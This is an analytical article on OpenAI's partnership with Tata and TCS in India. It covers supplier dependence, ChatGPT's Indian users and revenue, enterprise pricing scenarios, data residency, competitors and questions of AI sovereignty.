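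A supplier can also become unavailable. The US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came on 12 June 2026, the same day that Anthropic published its account of the TCS partnership, and access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A client that relied on either model would have needed a substitute for almost three weeks. OpenAI would have been an imperfect backup because it is subject to the same government. Lawfare reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at that government's request. Mistral, which is based in France, is less exposed to American orders.

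Many large companies seem to share these concerns. In November, TCS (2026) published a survey of 1,333 senior business and technology leaders in 25 countries and 12 industries, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Ninety per cent said "model independence" was an important factor in decisions about AI investment. TCS's press release doesn't define the term, but it presumably means being able to change models without rebuilding everything around them. Only 7 per cent had organisation-wide plans to keep operating if they had to switch provider.

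Such a plan would require an insurer with an AI claims agent, for example, to have a second model that its lawyers and security staff had already approved. The insurer would also need a set of old claims with known answers to test the replacement, and instructions that worked on both models.

TCS sells this kind of work, which gives it an interest in the survey's results. A client that picked one model and kept it would need less help from an integrator. The 7 per cent figure is more convincing than the 90 per cent figure, because respondents can easily call something important without acting on it, and executives have more reason to exaggerate their preparations than to understate them. However, the 7 per cent figure also suggests a large market for TCS.

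In a second survey, by Dataiku, 76 per cent of chief executives similarly thought their organisations already depended on too few AI suppliers, Tech Observer reported in May. But Dataiku also sells AI software, so its survey is not a disinterested check on TCS's.

### The case for one standard tool

TCS has to negotiate a contract, review security, set access permissions and train staff for each supplier it uses. It may pay for two or three licences for a person who uses only one. Employees also have to remember which assistant may see which client's data, and mistakes are more likely with more tools. With a single supplier, TCS might get a larger discount for a larger order, and teams could share instructions and good examples more easily.

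Results from Microsoft's customers give some support for concentrating on one tool. The Pioneer published Microsoft data showing that 91 per cent of Infosys employees with its AI tools used them at least once a month. Wipro reported saving more than 250,000 working days a quarter. Spread over 100,000 licences, that is about two and a half days per person, or 4 per cent of a quarter's working time. At TCS, the time needed for selected tasks fell by up to 35 per cent, but this figure excludes tasks where Copilot helped less. These results suggest that people will use an assistant built into software they already have open. They don't show that one tool works better than several, because Infosys and TCS also use other companies' AI.

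Sanjeev Vohra, technology chief at the business services company Genpact, similarly told Mills (2026), in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, that companies have "an overdose of technology" and that changing how people work is harder than giving them new tools. In Genpact's survey of 2,005 executives, 79 per cent said they had AI agents in regular use, but on average only 49 per cent of the AI projects they had funded in the past two years had delivered the expected value. Genpact sells help with reorganising work, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, just as TCS does in model independence. If Vohra is right, TCS would gain more from redesigning a few processes around Copilot than from adding ChatGPT and Claude to them.

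The two arguments apply to different work, so they conflict less than they seem to. TCS needs several models for client work because clients make their own choices. For its own office work, it could pick one assistant and keep others for the jobs they do better. That would put ChatGPT Enterprise in a weak position, because it overlaps heavily with Copilot, which more than 100,000 employees already have. Codex has a better chance of keeping a separate role, but it would have to compete with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

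## What the terms do for OpenAI in India

At TCS, ChatGPT competes with assistants that many employees already have. It has a very large audience in India, but most of those users probably pay OpenAI little or nothing. The Tata terms matter to OpenAI mainly as a way to reach customers with bigger budgets.

### More users than payers

OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February 2026. Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said that by November the country had more weekly users than any other and that its weekly users had doubled in number since January (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). He gave no figure for either month. If India had close to 100 million weekly users in January, it would now have around 200 million, or one in six of the 1.2 billion worldwide.

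Vijaye Raji, technology chief of OpenAI's applications business, made a similar claim in October, saying that twice as many people in India were using ChatGPT as a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). At least one of the two men was probably rounding, because if both were exact and used the same measure, there was almost no growth between October 2025 and January 2026, the period in which OpenAI began giving away a paid plan.

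OpenAI hasn't published how many Indians pay for ChatGPT. Worldwide, it had more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, counting business subscriptions, or about one in twelve weekly users, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The Indian share may well be lower, since Singh described turning users into subscribers as the challenge.

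OpenAI's low-cost plan in India is ChatGPT Go, at ₹399 a month, or about $4.20. Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025 could have it free for a year. The first free years ended in November 2026, as Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) warned, and OpenAI charges users the full price after their free year unless they cancel. OpenAI hasn't released the number of users who stayed, which would be strong evidence of Indian demand.

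Competitors' free offers have made paying for ChatGPT harder to justify. Google has offered its AI Pro plan free through the mobile network Jio, and the AI search company Perplexity its Pro plan through Airtel, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly responded by offering some Go subscribers three months at ₹99 a month if they try to cancel and give price as the reason and Google's Gemini as the alternative (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*).

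Advertising brings in some money from people who don't subscribe. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing ads to adults on the Free and Go plans in India in late August, with more than 50 brands expected in the first week. Businesses can start with a budget of ₹725 a day. OpenAI has not published its advertising revenue from India.

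OpenAI's revenue from Indian users depends heavily on the share who pay. If one in twelve of 100 million users paid ₹399 a month, OpenAI would take in roughly $420 million a year before taxes and payment fees. If one in a hundred did, it would take in roughly $50 million and would still have to cover the cost of serving the free users.

The next users may also have less to spend. Singh said most of India doesn't use English as its main language, and that OpenAI was concentrating on Hindi and regional languages, voice, and features for cheaper Android phones (杨, 2026, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*). Raji said the company was exploring a distinct version of its products for India. These changes could add many millions of users but little subscription revenue.

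### What the seats could earn

Business customers pay more per person. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise through its sales staff and doesn't publish a price. The nearest public price is for ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* lists a standard seat at $20 a month with annual billing or $25 with monthly billing. TCS couldn't use that plan for a large rollout, because a new subscription is limited to 200 seats.

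At $20 a month, 5,000 seats would bring OpenAI $1.2 million a year and 200,000 seats would bring $48 million. At $25, the totals would be $1.5 million and $60 million. The true price could be above or below this range. Enterprise is likely to cost more than Business, according to TechTarget's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise*, but large orders usually get a discount.

The large rollout that OpenAI described in February would be worth about $48 million, as much as about 950,000 Go subscribers paying full price, or about one in a hundred of its Indian users. The small rollout that Tata described would be worth about 24,000 subscribers, which hardly matters in a market of this size.

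These sums assume a flat fee per person, which is only one way OpenAI charges large employers. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* describes contracts that combine seats with payment for usage, and a separate type of seat for Codex that has no fixed monthly cost. Under some contracts, the customer buys a pool of credits for all its users to share. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* says that users can keep working after the credits run out, and that OpenAI may bill for the extra usage unless the customer has set a limit. OpenAI generally adjusts the bill for new seats every three months.

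Other contracts charge by the token. OpenAI's published rates differ for text sent to the model (input), recently sent text that has been stored (cached input), and text the model generates (output). The table applies these rates to two hypothetical employees who work 22 days a month. One asks 20 short questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The other uses Codex heavily, with a million tokens of new input, ten million of cached input and 100,000 of output a day.

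| Basis of charge | Per person, per month | 5,000 people, per year | 200,000 people, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat seat at the ChatGPT Business price | $20 | $1.2 million | $48 million |
| Short questions, on GPT-6 Sol | $4 | $0.2 million | $9.5 million |
| Heavy Codex use, on GPT-6.2 Sol | $88 | $5.3 million | $211 million |
| Heavy Codex use, on GPT-6.2 Astra | $352 | $21 million | $845 million |

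The last column is unrealistic for Codex, since TCS would be very unlikely to let 200,000 people run up such bills. But the table makes the February disagreement over seats look less important. Under usage pricing, 5,000 engineers who give Codex work all day on the most expensive of these models would bring in more than twice as much as 200,000 people who occasionally ask ChatGPT a question. Codex-only seats might not appear in a count of ChatGPT users.

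A large customer can also get seats free. In December, California's state and local agencies got access to ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user, half-price usage and no minimum commitment, according to *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026). On those terms, TCS could truthfully announce 200,000 seats and pay OpenAI almost nothing until people used them. Public bodies aren't typical buyers, but TCS also has unusual bargaining power as OpenAI's landlord and a seller of its products.

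This route will benefit OpenAI only if TCS gets ChatGPT and Codex into regular use. No price, seat count or usage figure has been published, so there is no evidence yet of how much revenue it has brought in.

### Tata's name beside OpenAI's other customers

A well-known customer can help a seller win others, especially when buyers are cautious. Singh said trust, security and confidence in returns all affect whether Indian companies adopt AI. Such a company may reason that its own lawyers and security staff can accept ChatGPT if TCS's have.

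OpenAI already had Indian names to show. In February OpenAI listed eight recent partners besides Tata:

- JioHotstar, a video streaming service
- Eternal, which owns the food delivery company Zomato
- Pine Labs and PhonePe, which handle payments
- Cars24, which sells used cars
- HCLTech, an IT services company
- CRED, an app for paying credit card bills
- MakeMyTrip, a travel booking company

Most of these are young internet businesses that adopt new software readily and write much of their own. Tata makes steel and cars and runs hotels, so its approval should carry more weight with a cement maker or an old family conglomerate. This is the strongest argument for Tata as a reference customer, but it has the least evidence behind it, because the only Tata company that either side has named as a user is TCS, which is a technology company like several of the others.

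Smaller companies may be better advertisements for OpenAI for now, because some can show a working product. Raji told Business Standard that JioHotstar uses voice AI to answer viewers' questions about specific overs in a cricket match. The service is easy to understand, and OpenAI's revenue from it can grow with the audience. Raji also said Indian delivery companies had reported good results with Codex, although he didn't name them and OpenAI had yet to publish the case studies. TCS has announced nothing as concrete about its own use of ChatGPT.

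TCS's name also helps OpenAI less because TCS has bought licences from OpenAI's competitors. Its purchases reassure a nervous buyer that AI assistants in general are acceptable, but give little guidance on which to choose. HCLTech is in the same position. In October it announced a "Global Premier Partnership" with Anthropic, according to Domain-b's *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to scale enterprise agentic AI* (2026).

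To show that Tata's name was winning it business, OpenAI would need customers to say the name had influenced them, or at least a jump in large Indian orders after February. Singh told The Economic Times that companies were moving from trials to everyday use, but he gave no count of customers or deployments. Even a count might not separate Tata's influence from the effects of better models, lower prices and the general growth in demand for AI.

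### TCS's clients and trained staff

TCS can introduce OpenAI to large organisations that OpenAI's own salespeople would need years to get to know. Most of them are outside India, so joint sales could be high and still do little for OpenAI in India. But TCS's Indian revenue is still roughly $470 million a quarter, and it includes work few competitors could match, such as running the computer systems behind India's passport offices, which TCS has done for more than a decade.

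OpenAI is also building its own sales operation in India. According to Raji, by October it had its planned offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru, as well as one in Delhi. In June it hired Singh, previously president of Uber's business in India and South Asia, as its first managing director for India (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director*). Raji said local teams help companies connect OpenAI's technology to their systems, but did not say how many people do this work or how many clients they serve.

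Indian companies can also buy ChatGPT Enterprise in other ways. Since November, a business has been able to buy it through its existing Amazon account and count eligible spending towards its existing Amazon spending commitment, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI has opened similar sales channels with Google Cloud and Oracle and that its partner network has reached 2,500 firms. An Indian bank that wants ChatGPT Enterprise and has a capable IT department no longer needs an integrator, even to handle the purchasing paperwork.

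TCS should therefore help OpenAI most where installation is hard. To do so, it would have to recommend OpenAI's models over the others it sells. Neither company has named an Indian client won this way.

Training could also help OpenAI, but more slowly. TCS employees who learn to work with ChatGPT may suggest it to clients, and those who leave may ask for it at their next employer. At TCS's attrition rate of 13.3 per cent, about 27,000 experienced users would move to other companies each year if ChatGPT were rolled out to 200,000 people, and about 670 if it were rolled out to 5,000.

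Many people in India already know how to use a chatbot. Dhruvaraj reported in September that India has more student users of ChatGPT than any other country. Engineers who can safely connect an agent to a bank's loan system are much scarcer, and TCS could train many of them, though they would probably learn Claude Code as well. Without figures for how many TCS staff hold OpenAI's certificates, or for what they do after earning them, the benefit to OpenAI is plausible but unmeasured.

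### Models that run in India

The software terms don't cover the data centre, but the centre could make the software easier to sell to government and other customers that need data residency. OpenAI also expects models running there to respond faster. It didn't name the data residency rules it had in mind.

India's strictest requirements to store data in the country apply to particular industries, and no general law requires businesses to keep all their data there. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered payment companies to store their payment data only in India. It later clarified that they could process a transaction abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back within a day. Insurance regulations from 2015 required insurers to keep electronic records of Indian policies and claims in data centres in India.

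The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, India's general privacy law, is more permissive and lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination. Rules published in November 2025 allow the government to order companies it designates as significant to keep specified kinds of personal data in India.

Storage and processing can happen in different places, so a customer has to ask about both. Suppose a payment company wants an agent to investigate failed transactions. If OpenAI stores the conversation in India but sends each question to a model in the United States, the company has to check whether any payment data stays there. If OpenAI runs the model in India too, compliance is simpler. Another solution is to store nothing. Raji said OpenAI's offerings for companies that build on its models include "zero data retention".

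OpenAI had some of these options before HyperVault. A copy of its pricing table from February 2026 lists India among the data residency regions but excludes data residency from the Business plan, which suggests it was for larger customers. OpenAI charges 10 per cent extra for regional processing on token-based Enterprise contracts, which would raise the heavy Codex user's bill on GPT-6.2 Astra from $352 a month to about $387. 杨 reports that OpenAI's models are also available through Amazon Bedrock, with requests processed inside India. A regulated company might therefore be able to start without waiting for Tata's data centres.

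HyperVault could still add a lot of capacity, which matters if government departments and large banks begin to run agents all day. But it doesn't appear to be in use yet. On 5 September TCS said HyperVault and its partners had committed 700 billion rupees (about $7.4 billion) to a campus in Hyderabad, Stan (2026) reported in *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad*. TCS had secured the 264-acre site, which is to have up to 1 gigawatt of capacity. Stan doesn't say whether OpenAI's first 100 megawatts will be there. In mid-November EconoTimes still described the 100 megawatts as planned, and neither OpenAI nor TCS seems to have announced an opening.

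HyperVault is probably not the reason for any government or regulated work OpenAI has won in India since February. Local processing also removes only one obstacle to winning such work. A public body may still have to run a tender, and a bank's regulator will care about errors and who is responsible for them wherever the model runs.

### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

OpenAI's competitors are strong in different parts of the Indian market. Google already has Android, which runs most Indian phones, and it offers Gemini free through Jio, so people don't have to pay for it or even look for it. In October 2025 Google promised to invest $15 billion over five years in an AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. It can wait for Gemini to become profitable in India because it already earns money from Indian users through search and YouTube.

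Microsoft has the best position in offices. The large Indian IT companies have bought Copilot in numbers that OpenAI hasn't publicly matched, and Microsoft can add it to software their staff already use. In December 2025 Microsoft announced $17.5 billion of investment in India over four years. It had also said it would offer Indian customers in-country processing of Copilot requests by the end of 2025, so OpenAI can't count on data residency to set it apart.

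Anthropic has focused mainly on businesses and programmers. It opened an office in Bengaluru the same week as OpenAI's February announcement, as Capacity noted, and has since signed up TCS and HCLTech. It doesn't need 100 million Indian users if it can win over the engineers who run up the largest bills. The usage figures above suggest why this could work.

OpenAI's advantage is that many Indians already choose to use ChatGPT themselves. An employer may find it easier to introduce a tool that its staff use at home. Tata helps OpenAI turn that familiarity into business sales, but the partnership does not stop competitors from selling to the same companies, as some already do.

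### Who controls the models

OpenAI calls the Tata project "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Critics can challenge that description because an American company would still own the models and decide when to update, restrict or withdraw them. They can argue that if Indian banks and ministries build their work around such models, India gives up some control over services it depends on, and a foreign government may gain influence over those services.

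This has already happened in India on a small scale. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, after Nayara went to court. AI models are exposed to the same risk. In June 2026 American export controls made Anthropic suspend two models. Placing the servers in Hyderabad would protect data from some foreign access, but OpenAI would still have to obey an American order.

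Altman answers that OpenAI wants to "build AI with India, for India, and in India". This claim has some merit. An Indian company will own 51 per cent of the data centre business, Indian engineers will learn to install and run advanced systems, and Indian companies can now use better models than they could soon build themselves. Refusing those models would also put India at a disadvantage, particularly its IT industry, which has to compete with foreign companies that use them. The Indian government has courted foreign AI companies while also funding domestic models, including one from the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, which it selected for support in April 2025.

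The argument for using foreign models is strongest when customers can leave. A bank that can switch models within days gives up little control, even if it uses OpenAI for most of its work. It gives up much more if it builds every process around one supplier's agents, and having the data centre in India doesn't change that. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in making it hard to leave, because customers who stay are worth more.
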